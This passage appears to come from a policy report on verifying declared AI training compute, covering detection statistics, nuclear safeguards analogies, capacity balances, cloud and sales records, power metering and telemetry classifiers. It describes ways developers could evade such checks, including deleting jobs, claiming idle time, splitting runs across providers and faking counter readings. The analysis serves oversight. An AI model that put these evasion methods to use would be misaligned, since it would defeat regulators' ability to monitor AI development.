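With the 5% shared bias, the chance of detection would not rise above 82%, however many periods the verifier checked. Utilisation is a likely source of such a bias. If the verifier assumes 40% throughout and the true figure is 44%, every estimate is about 9% too low. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a similar limit for power readings: longer measurement averages out the meter's noise but not the uncertainty about how much computation the energy was used for.

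A verifier who mistakes a shared bias for independent errors will also accuse too many honest developers. The verifier would set the alarm threshold at 1.645 × 2.9 × 10^24, or 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true error is 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. About 32% of honest reports would then trigger an alarm, instead of the intended 5%.

Recomputation can also hide a shortfall. In Scher and Thiergart's example, it adds 50% to the declared operations, while the true total for the three clusters is only 14% above the reported one, so a verifier who measured all operations without separating recomputation would see nothing unusual.

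This shortfall is within the European Commission's 30% margin, but a developer that knew the true total could not rely on that margin, because it covers only estimates made in the provider's "best judgement". Logs only record what the chips did, so the Commission would need other evidence, such as internal messages, to prove what the developer knew.

A 36% chance of detection could still deter a large company, because the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. But a flag would not prove that a report is false. If five reports in 100 had this shortfall and the rest were honest, the test would flag about two of the false reports and five of the honest ones.

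### How nuclear inspectors handle false accounts

Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem since the 1970s. A plant that processes plutonium or uranium keeps accounts of its material, and the inspectors have to detect a loss even if the operator has falsified those accounts. The main figure in the accounts is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

**MUF = opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock**

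A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 102 kg has a MUF of 8 kg. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as its "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero where operators count whole items, and any other result calls for an investigation. A non-zero MUF is normal where they process powders and liquids, because of measurement error. The expected error is about 1% for a plant that reprocesses plutonium. That is 8 kg at a plant handling 800 kg, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect an 8 kg loss only about 26% of the time.

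GPU-hours are closer to the counted items, because a cluster has a whole number of chips and a month has a known number of hours. A FLOP total depends on an estimated utilisation, which makes it more like the powders and liquids. A verifier can therefore treat an unexplained gap in GPU-hours much more strictly than the same percentage gap in FLOP.

The glossary describes two ways to conceal a theft. In "diversion into MUF", the operator removes material, keeps truthful accounts and hopes that the loss looks like measurement error. In "diversion into D", the operator leaves the accounts unchanged, so they still list the stolen material and still balance. Inspectors can then find the theft only by measuring the containers themselves.

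The D in this name is a statistic that compares the operator's declarations with the inspectors' measurements:

**D = number of items × average of (declared amount − measured amount) in the sample**

If inspectors measure 20 of 200 drums and find an average of 40 grams less per drum than declared, D is 200 × 0.04, or 8 kg. They also test each drum separately, because one badly falsified drum can have little effect on the average. D is better for detecting small differences that all point in the same direction.

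Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, give the uncertainty of D when the size of an error does not depend on the size of the item:

**variance of D = (number of items)² × (random variance ÷ sample size + systematic variance)**

A larger sample shrinks only the random part, just as more measurements could not remove the shared bias in the twelve-period example. Falsification also makes D more variable, according to *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, because the result depends on how many falsified items end up in the sample.

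Inspectors estimate the size of these errors from earlier inspections. In simulations by Burr and colleagues, four earlier measurements were too few for a useful estimate, while ten from each of three to five inspections gave better results and were typically feasible to collect. A new system for checking compute would have no such history, and the developer might have falsified the first records it collects. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a similar weakness in electrical monitoring, which can miss hidden training if the operator also trained during the reference recording.

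An operator can combine both methods of concealment, for example by hiding 4 kg in measurement error and another 4 kg behind false drum records. Apart from measurement error, its own accounts would then show a MUF of 4 kg, while a balance based on the inspectors' measurements would show 8 kg. *Use of (D, MUF) and maximum-likelihood methods for detecting falsification and diversion* compares two tests for such cases. One checks D and MUF, and the other is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data would be with and without a theft. The likelihood-ratio test performed better when the operator had both taken material and falsified records.

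Avenhaus and Nakicenovic's *Material Accountability and Its Verification* calculates the overall chance of detection for different diversion strategies. A compute verifier should do the same and pay most attention to the strategy it is least likely to catch, since a developer that knows the tests can choose that one.

Much of this carries over to compute.

| Nuclear plant | AI cluster |
|---|---|
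| A loss smaller than the measurement error | A shortfall smaller than the error in the FLOP estimate |
| False records of what the drums contain | False records of what the jobs did |
| Unverified waste and discards, which an operator can use to adjust MUF | Unverified idle time and failed jobs, which a developer can use to explain missing hours |
| Measuring the remaining stock | No equivalent |

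The last row shows the biggest difference. Plutonium remains after the accounting period, so an inspector can weigh it and compare the result with the records, and the IAEA can seal a container until someone has time to measure it. A GPU-hour is gone once the chip has run, so it can't be sealed or measured later. A verifier has to arrange its own measurements before the run or use what the run left behind, such as saved checkpoints, which make it possible to repeat parts of the work.

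A plutonium thief's accounts still list the stolen material, so an inspector may pick the falsified drum in a sample, but a developer that omits a job leaves no entry to sample. A verifier can find the omission only by accounting for all the time on the cluster's chips, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats as a separate goal from checking declared work. Sampling is more useful against mislabelled jobs, because they still have entries in the log.

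### Limiting what the developer can change

Repair methods become safer if the verifier fixes the figures that the developer could not have altered.

In the integer program described earlier, fixing a figure means setting its switch δ to 0. If C's figure of 26 million comes from an unrelated cloud company's records of this model's jobs, the verifier can fix it, and the smallest repair then raises C's job records to 26 million and the reported total to 72 million. If the verifier instead fixed C's job records and the developer had removed some of them, the program would have to return a wrong total of 63 million.

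If C has no outside record, the verifier should give the range of totals compatible with the evidence it can trust. Suppose unrelated cloud companies confirm the totals for A and B, but the developer owns C, which has 13,000 chips and worked on the model for at most 90 days. C could have supplied between zero and 28 million GPU-hours.

| What the verifier relies on | Total, in millions of GPU-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
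|---|---|---|
| The repair with the fewest changes | 63 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| All repairs that pass the weaker test | 63 to 72 | 9.0 × 10^25 to 1.03 × 10^26 |
| Only the totals for A and B and the capacity of C | 46 to 74 | 6.6 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26 |
| The same, with the reported total as a minimum | 63 to 74 | 9.0 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26 |

In the last row, the verifier can reasonably treat the reported 63 million as a minimum, because a company that wants to stay below a threshold has no reason to overstate its compute. This reasoning would not work for a disclosure of how a company divides its compute, because the company might well exaggerate the share it uses for safety research.

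Even the widest of these ranges is above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the false report can't change that finding. The question about 10^26 FLOP is still unresolved, and the developer could also have used a cluster that the verifier doesn't know about. Repair methods can't settle either issue without evidence from outside the developer's records.

An independent record limits which false reports can go undetected. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) considers a reactor operator who misreports the reactor's power to hide the removal of fuel. This misreporting was among the factors that most affected the test's performance. But the false figures would have to match the antineutrino counts, which the inspector collects and keeps, and the operator would have to tailor them to the fuel removed. Independent power meters could similarly limit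 what a developer could misreport without being detected.

Erben and colleagues suggest two sources of evidence that don't depend on logs. One is the model's performance. Language models have tended to improve predictably with more training compute, so a regulator could roughly estimate the total from test results. This might expose a report that was ten times too low, but a shortfall of one-eighth, as in the three-cluster example, would be too small to distinguish from the effects of differences in data and training methods.

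The other is whistleblowers. The AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, and Erben and colleagues suggest considering a dedicated programme that also covers staff at cloud companies. Whistleblowers' testimony could settle whether someone mistyped an entry for cluster C or removed the missing jobs, which the figures alone cannot show.

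## Checking that the logs cover every chip

A developer can delete a job from its logs, but that doesn't change how many chips the cluster had. A verifier who knows that number can ask the developer to account for every hour each chip was available.

### The capacity balance

The check uses one equation for each cluster and period:

**chips × hours = logged use + idle time**

Logged use covers every job on the cluster, whichever model or customer it was for. Idle time is all the remaining time, including when machines are being repaired, kept as spares or waiting to enter service.

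*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this kind of check compute accounting. The check compares the hours the chips were active with the hours the declared work accounts for. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the active hours, the developer can't have done anything large in secret on that cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing verified work with the data centres' full capacity, which means verifying idle and offline chips too. A verifier who works from job logs needs to use full capacity, because deleting a job from the log makes its hours look idle.

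The verifier first counts the chips and finds out when each one entered and left service. It then adds up the GPU-hours of every job in the log, subtracts the total from the GPU-hours the chips could have supplied, and asks the developer to explain the difference with documents such as repair tickets and delivery notes. Some hours will probably remain unexplained, and according to Scher and Thiergart, the developer has to show that there are too few of them for a violation.

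The number of unexplained chip-hours that matters depends on the rule being checked. Two million are too few for a secret run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 7 million. But they could be enough to put a declared run over a threshold if its reported total is just below it.

### The three clusters over 90 days

Suppose clusters A, B and C did nothing but train the example model for 90 days, or 2,160 hours. The verifier counts the chips and finds 12,500 at C, fewer than the 13,000 assumed earlier.

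| Cluster | Chips | Capacity | Logged jobs | Idle time | Idle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 25.9 | 24 | 1.9 | 7% |
| B | 11,000 | 23.8 | 22 | 1.8 | 7% |
| C | 12,500 | 27.0 | 17 | 10.0 | 37% |
| All three | 35,500 | 76.7 | 63 | 13.7 | 18% |

(Capacity, logged jobs and idle time are in millions of GPU-hours.)

C's idle time equals the whole cluster sitting idle for 33 days, which is long enough to include the 9 million GPU-hours in dispute. If C's accounts are right and its chips worked for 26 million GPU-hours, they would have been idle only 4% of the time, much closer to the 7% at A and B.

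Hardware failures could explain the idle time at A and B. Meta had about one failure for every 50,000 GPU-hours while training Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). At the same rate, A would have had about 480 failures during its 24 million logged hours. If each failure stopped the whole cluster, the idle time comes to 20 minutes per failure at A and 22 at B. C would have had about 340 failures and would have needed 2 hours and 20 minutes to recover from each. Recovery could take that long, since job 48377 in the earlier table started two hours after the crash before it, but C's operators would have to explain why they took seven times as long as A's.

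This is a good reason to open an inquiry, but it doesn't prove that anyone deleted a job. The balance shows only that C had enough capacity to do the missing work. C would also be 37% idle if half of its chips entered service 67 days late, or if a cooling failure shut it down for a month. Late starts are common. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates how much computing capacity the largest AI developers use, assumes that chips start work between six weeks and six months after their sale.

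The developer doesn't have to explain every idle hour. The 10^26 threshold, 70.2 million GPU-hours in this example, is 7.2 million above the total in the job records. The three clusters have 13.7 million idle hours between them. If the model used no other cluster, the developer can show that it stayed below the threshold by documenting 6.5 million of those hours, for example with the delivery notes for chips that arrived late at C. If it can document only 4 million, the model could still have crossed the threshold.

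### How a developer can make the balance add up

The easiest way to hide work from this check is to claim that the chips were idle. An idle hour has no job record, so the developer only has to invent a reason for it. The verifier can make this harder by requiring the developer to log the cause of each long idle period when it happens, since it is easier to invent a fitting reason months later. The verifier can also use power readings to check whether the chips were idle. If chips will go unused for weeks, the operator can disconnect their main and backup power, which Scher and Thiergart think verifiers could confirm with existing methods.

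A developer can also exaggerate how many hours its permitted work took. This matters when the verifier credits each declared job with the GPU-hours it should have needed, as in one of the methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*:

**hours credited = FLOP of the declared job ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)**

A permitted job of 10^25 FLOP on H100s would take 7.0 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, but only 5.6 million at 50%. If the verifier assumes 40% and the developer reaches 50%, the developer has 1.4 million GPU-hours free for secret work. The paper therefore recommends assuming a high utilisation, but that can produce false alarms. If the verifier assumes 50%, an honest developer who reaches only 40% will be unable to account for 1.4 million GPU-hours. The paper suggests basing the assumption on what similar jobs have achieved, and even helping less efficient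 developers to catch up.

A developer with different types of servers has another way to exaggerate how much computing time its declared work took. Suppose one server can do 100 units of training or 200 units of inference in an hour, while another can do 200 units of training or 100 of inference. The developer declares that each server spent the hour on the work it does worse, producing 100 units of training and 100 of inference in total. If it instead swapped the jobs, each server finished in half an hour and was free for undeclared work for the other half. To prevent this, the verifier could accept only declarations that assign work to the servers nearly efficiently.

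The balance also fails if the chip count is wrong. A thousand uncounted H100s would supply 2.16 million GPU-hours in 90 days. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and test that the machines work. It cites the 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle servers to China in a scheme that involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers.

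A developer hiding compute wants inspectors to find fewer chips than there are, which is the opposite of a smuggler's aim. Inspectors checking compute therefore have to look for racks and rooms missing from the inventory, as well as confirm the machines listed in it.

This check cannot detect false labels. If the developer had kept the 9 million GPU-hours in C's log but labeled them as another project's, C would have looked 4% idle and the balance would have shown nothing suspicious.

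### What cloud companies and suppliers can confirm

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has its own count of them. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries, keeping records for regulators and helping to verify what their customers do.

Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit in which the cloud company collects its allocation logs and billing records for each customer and converts the usage to FLOP with the hardware formula. The company then adds up each customer's jobs, compares the sum with the hours it billed and reports the totals twice a year. The audit is meant for possible US limits on how much compute foreign cloud companies may sell. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to cloud computing.

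A bill for reserved chips includes their idle hours, so the verifier can get the total capacity from the bill and the hours allocated to jobs from the cloud company's logs. If the developer had rented all of cluster B, the bill would show 23.8 million GPU-hours and the logs would show 22 million, and the developer would only need to explain the difference.

If the developer owns the cluster, the companies that sold the chips can confirm how many it bought. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors. Epoch AI has already used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). However, it identified the sites of only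 15% of the chips. The owner is also often not the user, since cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

Sales records include chips that nobody has installed yet. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running, with a 90% interval of 55% to 88%. A verifier who assumed that every chip sold had been installed could conclude that an honest company was leaving about a third of its capacity idle.

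Power contracts give a rough upper limit on the number of chips. At Epoch AI's figure of about 1,450 watts per H100, which includes a share of the server and other computing equipment, the 12,500 chips at C would need about 18 megawatts. If C had a contract for 30 megawatts, the verifier should ask what else was on the site. The difference might have an innocent explanation, because cooling also takes power and developers reserve capacity for later expansion.

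### What a company's accounts can check

Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving customers took $2.38 billion of this, and Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. The prospectus doesn't break the spending down by type of chip, state the power capacity, or explain how Anthropic divides its compute between training, research and serving customers.

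Dividing the spending by a rental price gives an approximate number of hours. At $1.50 per H100-equivalent hour, within the range Epoch AI cites for long contracts in 2025, $8.95 billion buys 6.0 billion hours, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents running nonstop for the half-year. At $2, it buys 4.5 billion hours, or about 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

These figures are accurate enough to test a claim about the whole company. If Anthropic said that half of its compute went to serving users, that would be hard to reconcile with the prospectus, in which paying and free users together accounted for at most about a third of the spending. But the figures are much too coarse to check the total for one model. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the 9 million GPU-hours in dispute in the three-cluster example would cost $13.5 million, or 0.15% of a half-year bill this large. An entire run of 10^26 FLOP would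 cost about $105 million, or 1.2% of the bill.

Spending also depends more on capacity than on use. Anthropic records the expense as compute becomes available to it, so an idle chip can cost as much as a busy one. The prospectus still helps to test claims of idle time, because Anthropic states in it that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. A company that tells investors this would struggle to explain to a verifier why one of its clusters was 37% idle.

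The supplier contracts in the prospectus may be more useful to a verifier than the spending total. They name eight companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. A verifier could ask each company for records and would notice if the developer's list of clusters left out one of these suppliers. The prospectus also mentions deals that it does not describe, so a verifier couldn't treat the eight companies as a complete list of suppliers.

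Epoch AI's estimates provide an outside check on developers that publish less.

| Developer | Estimated compute in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |

(All figures are in H100-equivalents.)

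Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI started from the power capacity that the company disclosed, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the figure in the table. The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors implies that Anthropic had about 75% as much power capacity at the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. A verifier relying on spending alone could therefore have greatly underestimated Anthropic's capacity.

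The interval for Anthropic's chip count is 0.88 million H100-equivalents wide. Over 90 days, that many chips could supply 1.9 billion GPU-hours, enough for 27 runs of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. An estimate this uncertain can't reveal a missing run, but it could show that a company had left half of its clusters out of its declaration.

### Runs split between several providers

A developer can keep each provider's records below a threshold by dividing a training run among several providers. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare this to splitting a large bank transaction into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. The developer might train on one provider's chips and then continue from the saved model on another's, or use several providers at once. It might also disguise training as other work, such as a weather simulation.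 Their method for detecting these tactics depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | How far it holds, according to Seferis and Fist |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud companies can support frontier training | Likely, because the equipment is so expensive |
| They record the hardware, duration and network traffic of each job | Largely true already |
| They know who their customers are | They already collect names, billing details and internet addresses |
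| They report large jobs to each other or to a regulator | Only partly true, and it would need cooperation between countries |
| The developer wants to finish within about 18 months | Likely, since a typical run takes about 100 days |

The first assumption already barely holds. The contracts that Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware describe involve nine companies that rent chips to leading developers, none of them Chinese. Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important, but every additional company makes the reporting system harder to organise.

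The method first sorts jobs by their total operations, their speed and the rate at which their servers exchange data. It classifies a job as training if it exceeds the limits on all three measures, and as possible training if it exceeds only one or two. If the legal threshold is 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for a single job, so that the method still detects fairly small pieces of a training run.

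It then adds up each customer's possible training jobs across all providers. It combines jobs that followed one another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a large amount of data. An inspector looks closer if the sum is above the legal threshold, or if the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

If A, B and C belonged to three different cloud companies and their records showed 24, 22 and 26 million GPU-hours, no company would have seen more than 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Combining the records with the method would give 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the threshold.

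Seferis and Fist conclude that the method works against every kind of splitting and disguise they considered, with one exception. On disguises, they argue that a developer can add fake activity to a training job but can't remove the computation that training needs. They reasoned through scenarios and ran no experiments, so the method has no measured detection rate or false-alarm rate.

The method could often raise false alarms because it adds up a customer's jobs whether or not they trained the same model. A developer that trained many unrelated models one after another could easily exceed the limit. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections in order to miss fewer runs, which is reasonable because so few companies can afford frontier training. The inspector would still have to find out which jobs trained the same model.

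Seferis and Fist acknowledge one exception, a run whose parts train almost independently and exchange very little data. The experiments they cite cut communication about 500-fold, but only for models with up to a billion parameters. Rahman describes a more recent model with 72 billion parameters, trained over the internet, whose developers compressed the exchanged updates by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality. The exception is therefore a more serious weakness than the earlier experiments suggested.

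The method also relies on correct customer identities, since it adds up jobs customer by customer. If a developer rented some of its chips through a company with no visible connection to it, its total would omit the jobs run on those chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that sellers of AI chips check who ultimately owns their high-risk customers, and cloud companies could do the same.

### Clusters that nobody declared

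None of these checks covers a site the verifier does not know about. Rahman finds that frontier-scale data centres are too large to hide from satellites and electricity grid monitoring, but that hardware spread over much smaller sites could escape checks on heat and power.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. Sites above that size need cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. The estimate draws on a satellite-image study in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A single study with four small sites is weak evidence for an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

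A site just below that limit could still reach the EU threshold in about a month. Only about 4,200 H100s running for 90 days would supply the 9 million GPU-hours disputed in the example. A much larger site might also escape notice if the developer actively conceals it. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

It may be easier to keep track of the chips than to find the buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach because only a few companies make AI chips, and because advances in distributed training let many data centres work as one. Existing inventories still have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could identify the owners of many of the 4.5 million untraced chips, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. A cluster the size of C would need only about 1% of that remainder,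 so a public inventory can't confirm that A, B and C were the developer's only clusters.

Rahman recommends a chip registry combined with whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and checks on large hardware purchases. A run spread over many small sites is less efficient than one in a single data centre, so it needs more chips and more people to install and maintain them. The extra chip purchases could appear in the registry, and any of the additional employees could report the run.

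## Comparing the logs with independent measurements

A busy AI chip uses several times as much electricity as an idle one, so meter readings can reveal when a developer has deleted jobs from its logs and claimed that the chips were idle. More frequent measurements of power or current can also show what kind of work the chips were doing. Researchers have tested both methods, including against operators who try to defeat them.

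### The energy used by cluster C

Cluster C's accounts show 26 million GPU-hours and its job records only 17 million, and its 12,500 chips had enough idle time to have done the missing work. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so the chips would have used about this much energy on the missing hours:

**9 million GPU-hours × 0.7 kW = 6.3 GWh**

Spread over 90 days, that is a constant load of 2.9 megawatts, which a meter would easily show. The actual gap is a little smaller because idle chips use power too. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 63 and 96 watts on an idle A100. The table assumes 80 watts for an idle H100.

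| | Busy GPU-hours | Idle GPU-hours | Energy if busy chips draw 0.70 kW | Energy if they draw 0.57 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's job records are right | 17 million | 10 million | 12.7 GWh | 10.5 GWh |
| C's accounts are right | 26 million | 1 million | 18.3 GWh | 14.9 GWh |

Chips rarely reach their rated power, and Mytton's *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?* calls it a common error to treat the rating as the actual draw. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, but the highest draw measured during training was about 8.4 kilowatts, 18% less. The last column therefore applies the same reduction to the chips' rated power.

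In both columns, the accounts imply over 40% more energy than the job records. The verifier can also use the rated power to calculate a minimum number of busy hours. If C's chips used 14.9 GWh, they must have been busy for at least 20.5 million GPU-hours, even if they drew the full 700 watts whenever they were busy. The job records would then be missing at least 3.5 million GPU-hours.

That minimum would not show whether the model crossed the 10^26 threshold, which it did only if C supplied more than 24.2 million GPU-hours. The verifier would need to know how much power the chips actually drew when busy. Clusters A and B are a good source for this, because they trained the same model on the same chips and their accounts agree with their job records.

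Changes in the load over time can also help test these explanations. If all of C sat idle for 33 days, its chips' power draw would have dropped to about 1 megawatt during those days. If half of the chips arrived 67 days late, the draw would have been around 4.4 megawatts until they arrived and 8.8 megawatts afterwards. A steady load of 8.5 megawatts for the whole period would rule out both explanations.

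A site meter also records the power used by cooling, other server parts and any other machines in the building, which the verifier has to subtract. The meter can't show what the chips were working on. If its reading matched C's accounts, the developer could no longer say that C was idle, but it could still say that the extra hours went to a different project.

### From energy to FLOP

A verifier could also try to calculate FLOP directly from energy, without using any job records. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* does this by subtracting the energy that went on anything other than arithmetic and dividing the rest by the energy cost of one operation:

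**FLOP = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per FLOP**

A power sensor measures the energy used above idle. The researcher found the formula's energy-use and overhead terms by fitting it to training jobs with known FLOP counts on the same hardware. On 21 honest jobs on the Jetson, a small single-board computer, the estimates were off by 4.5% on average.

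The researcher then repeated the experiment in 2026 on two V100s, data-centre chips several generations older than the H100, and ran each of 88 training configurations ten times. For each of 200 random splits, the researcher calibrated each estimator on two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the remaining third.

| Estimator | Median error on honest runs |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory activity and traffic between the chips | 15.1% |
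| Formula with power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | 10.4% |

The extra signals made the formula less accurate, contrary to what the researcher had expected. This helps verifiers, because a power meter is much easier to install than sensors for memory and chip-to-chip traffic.

These errors are still too large for a verifier to reliably detect the discrepancy in the three-cluster example, where the reported compute is 12.5% below the sum of the cluster totals. If the errors are normally distributed, a median error of 10.4% corresponds to a standard error of about 15%. A verifier who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would then detect a shortfall of this size only about one time in five. Measuring more chips would not reduce a calibration error shared by all the measurements.

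In the adversarial tests, the researcher tried to make the estimates too low, using at most twice the GPU-hours of an honest run. The strongest method raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single result was 41% too low. That error would make a run of 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP look like one of about 6 × 10^25. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on honest runs but also the easiest to manipulate. In another test, the software that detects where each run starts and ends counted one run as four, so each part could fall below a threshold unless someone added them up.

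One person designed both the estimators and the attacks, and an independent team might find stronger attacks. The jobs trained on random text, and the power readings came from the chips' own sensors, which a dishonest operator might control. An attacker might therefore achieve more than 41%.

Knowing more about the job makes power readings much more informative. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) measured almost 3,000 honest training runs on six chip models and fitted straight lines to predict power from utilisation. With one line per chip model, the predictions were off by about 10%. With a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of texts the chip processes at once), the error fell to about 1%, though this was on the same runs used to fit the lines.

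A verifier has to use the line in reverse, estimating utilisation from power, which magnifies the error. On the A100, each percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts, and the single line was off by 11%. A busy A100 draws roughly 370 watts, so an 11% error is about 41 watts, or nine percentage points of utilisation. A chip estimated at 40% utilisation could easily have been at 31% or 49%. At the smallest batch size, utilisation fell below 1.3%, but the chips still drew about 60% as much power as at the largest. High power use therefore shows that a chip was busy, but it may have been doing very little useful arithmetic.

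Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much work an operator could hide if the verifier knew only the total energy used. On an A100, one operation took between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even with 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation varied from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules. They express the hidden work as a share of the chip's capacity, which is the most operations it could perform in the declared number format during the period.

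| What the verifier knows, besides the total energy | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also, the energy that the declared work should take, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Also, that each hidden operation costs at least as much energy as in a tested language-model layer | 0.071 |
| Also, that the chip was working throughout, so it never drew as little as a cold chip | 0.059 |

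The first limit is above 1 because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. It also assumes that a hidden operation uses no more energy than multiplying zeros, which would not train anything, so it exaggerates the practical risk. Even so, a check on total energy missed the hidden work every time when Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of runs with the same total energy. One run in each pair included hidden work equal to 19% to 41% of capacity.

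The lower limits depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which affects how much energy each operation uses. No deployable method can currently determine the clock speed without trusting the operator, and if it is unknown, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit at about 1. If the best figure of 0.059 also applied to C's H100s, which nobody has tested, the operator could hide about 4 million GPU-hours of work at 40% utilisation, less than half of the disputed amount.

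Energy use is therefore much better evidence of how long C's chips were busy than of how many operations they performed. If the chips were busy for only 17 million GPU-hours, each busy chip would have had to draw about 1.03 kilowatts to account for the 18.3 GWh, far above an H100's rating.

### Recognising training from chip counters

Chip telemetry comes from built-in counters. Training affects their readings because the backward pass triples the operations for each token. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether they could distinguish training from other work by reading nine of these counters once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H100. They then trained a random forest, a program in which hundreds of simple decision trees vote on the answer.

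The classifier was right for 98.2% of 30-second recordings. It was also over 99% accurate on each of the nine chip models when trained only on the other eight.

About 3% of the recordings without training triggered a false alarm. C's 12,500 chips would produce 36 million such recordings a day, so at that rate the classifier would raise about a million false alarms on a day with no training. A verifier should therefore combine the results for each job before deciding whether to investigate.

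Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds in which an attacker tried new disguises and the defender retrained the classifier on them. On average, the final classifier correctly labeled about 92% of recordings from a type of disguise it had not seen. The hardest tests came in the last round, when the attacker knew how the classifier worked. The detection rate fell to as low as 6% before retraining. After retraining, it was 43% to 87% for disguises missing from the training data and 100% for those in it.

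A verifier should keep the details of its classifier secret and update it often. Training was much harder to hide on several chips than on one, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of multi-chip training, even when it had not been trained on the disguise. This is encouraging because frontier models need thousands of chips, but the largest test used only eight.

All of these results assume that the counter readings are genuine. The operator controls the software that reads the counters, so it could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. A better classifier would not help, because the false readings would look exactly like genuine ones.

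Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that the counters would need. The monitoring software would have to read the counters through hardware that the operator can't alter. The chip would have to sign the readings so that nobody can replay old ones. And the machine would have to prove that it was running the approved monitoring software. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the necessary hardware and firmware do not exist yet.

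If the developer rents its chips from an unrelated cloud company, that company controls the host machines, and the counters can be useful evidence without special hardware. If the developer owns the cluster, the verifier can at least add up the power that the chips report and compare it with an outside meter. This would expose readings that were far too low but miss false readings that add up to a realistic total.

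### Measuring current outside the chip

A verifier can use its own sensor instead of trusting the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a later version of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of honest work, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and trained a classifier to sort them into training, inference and non-AI work. The classifier was right 97% of the time on language models left out of its training data.

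Another 680 recordings covered training disguised in four ways. The classifier was tested on each disguise after learning from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth, which an extra rule raised to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

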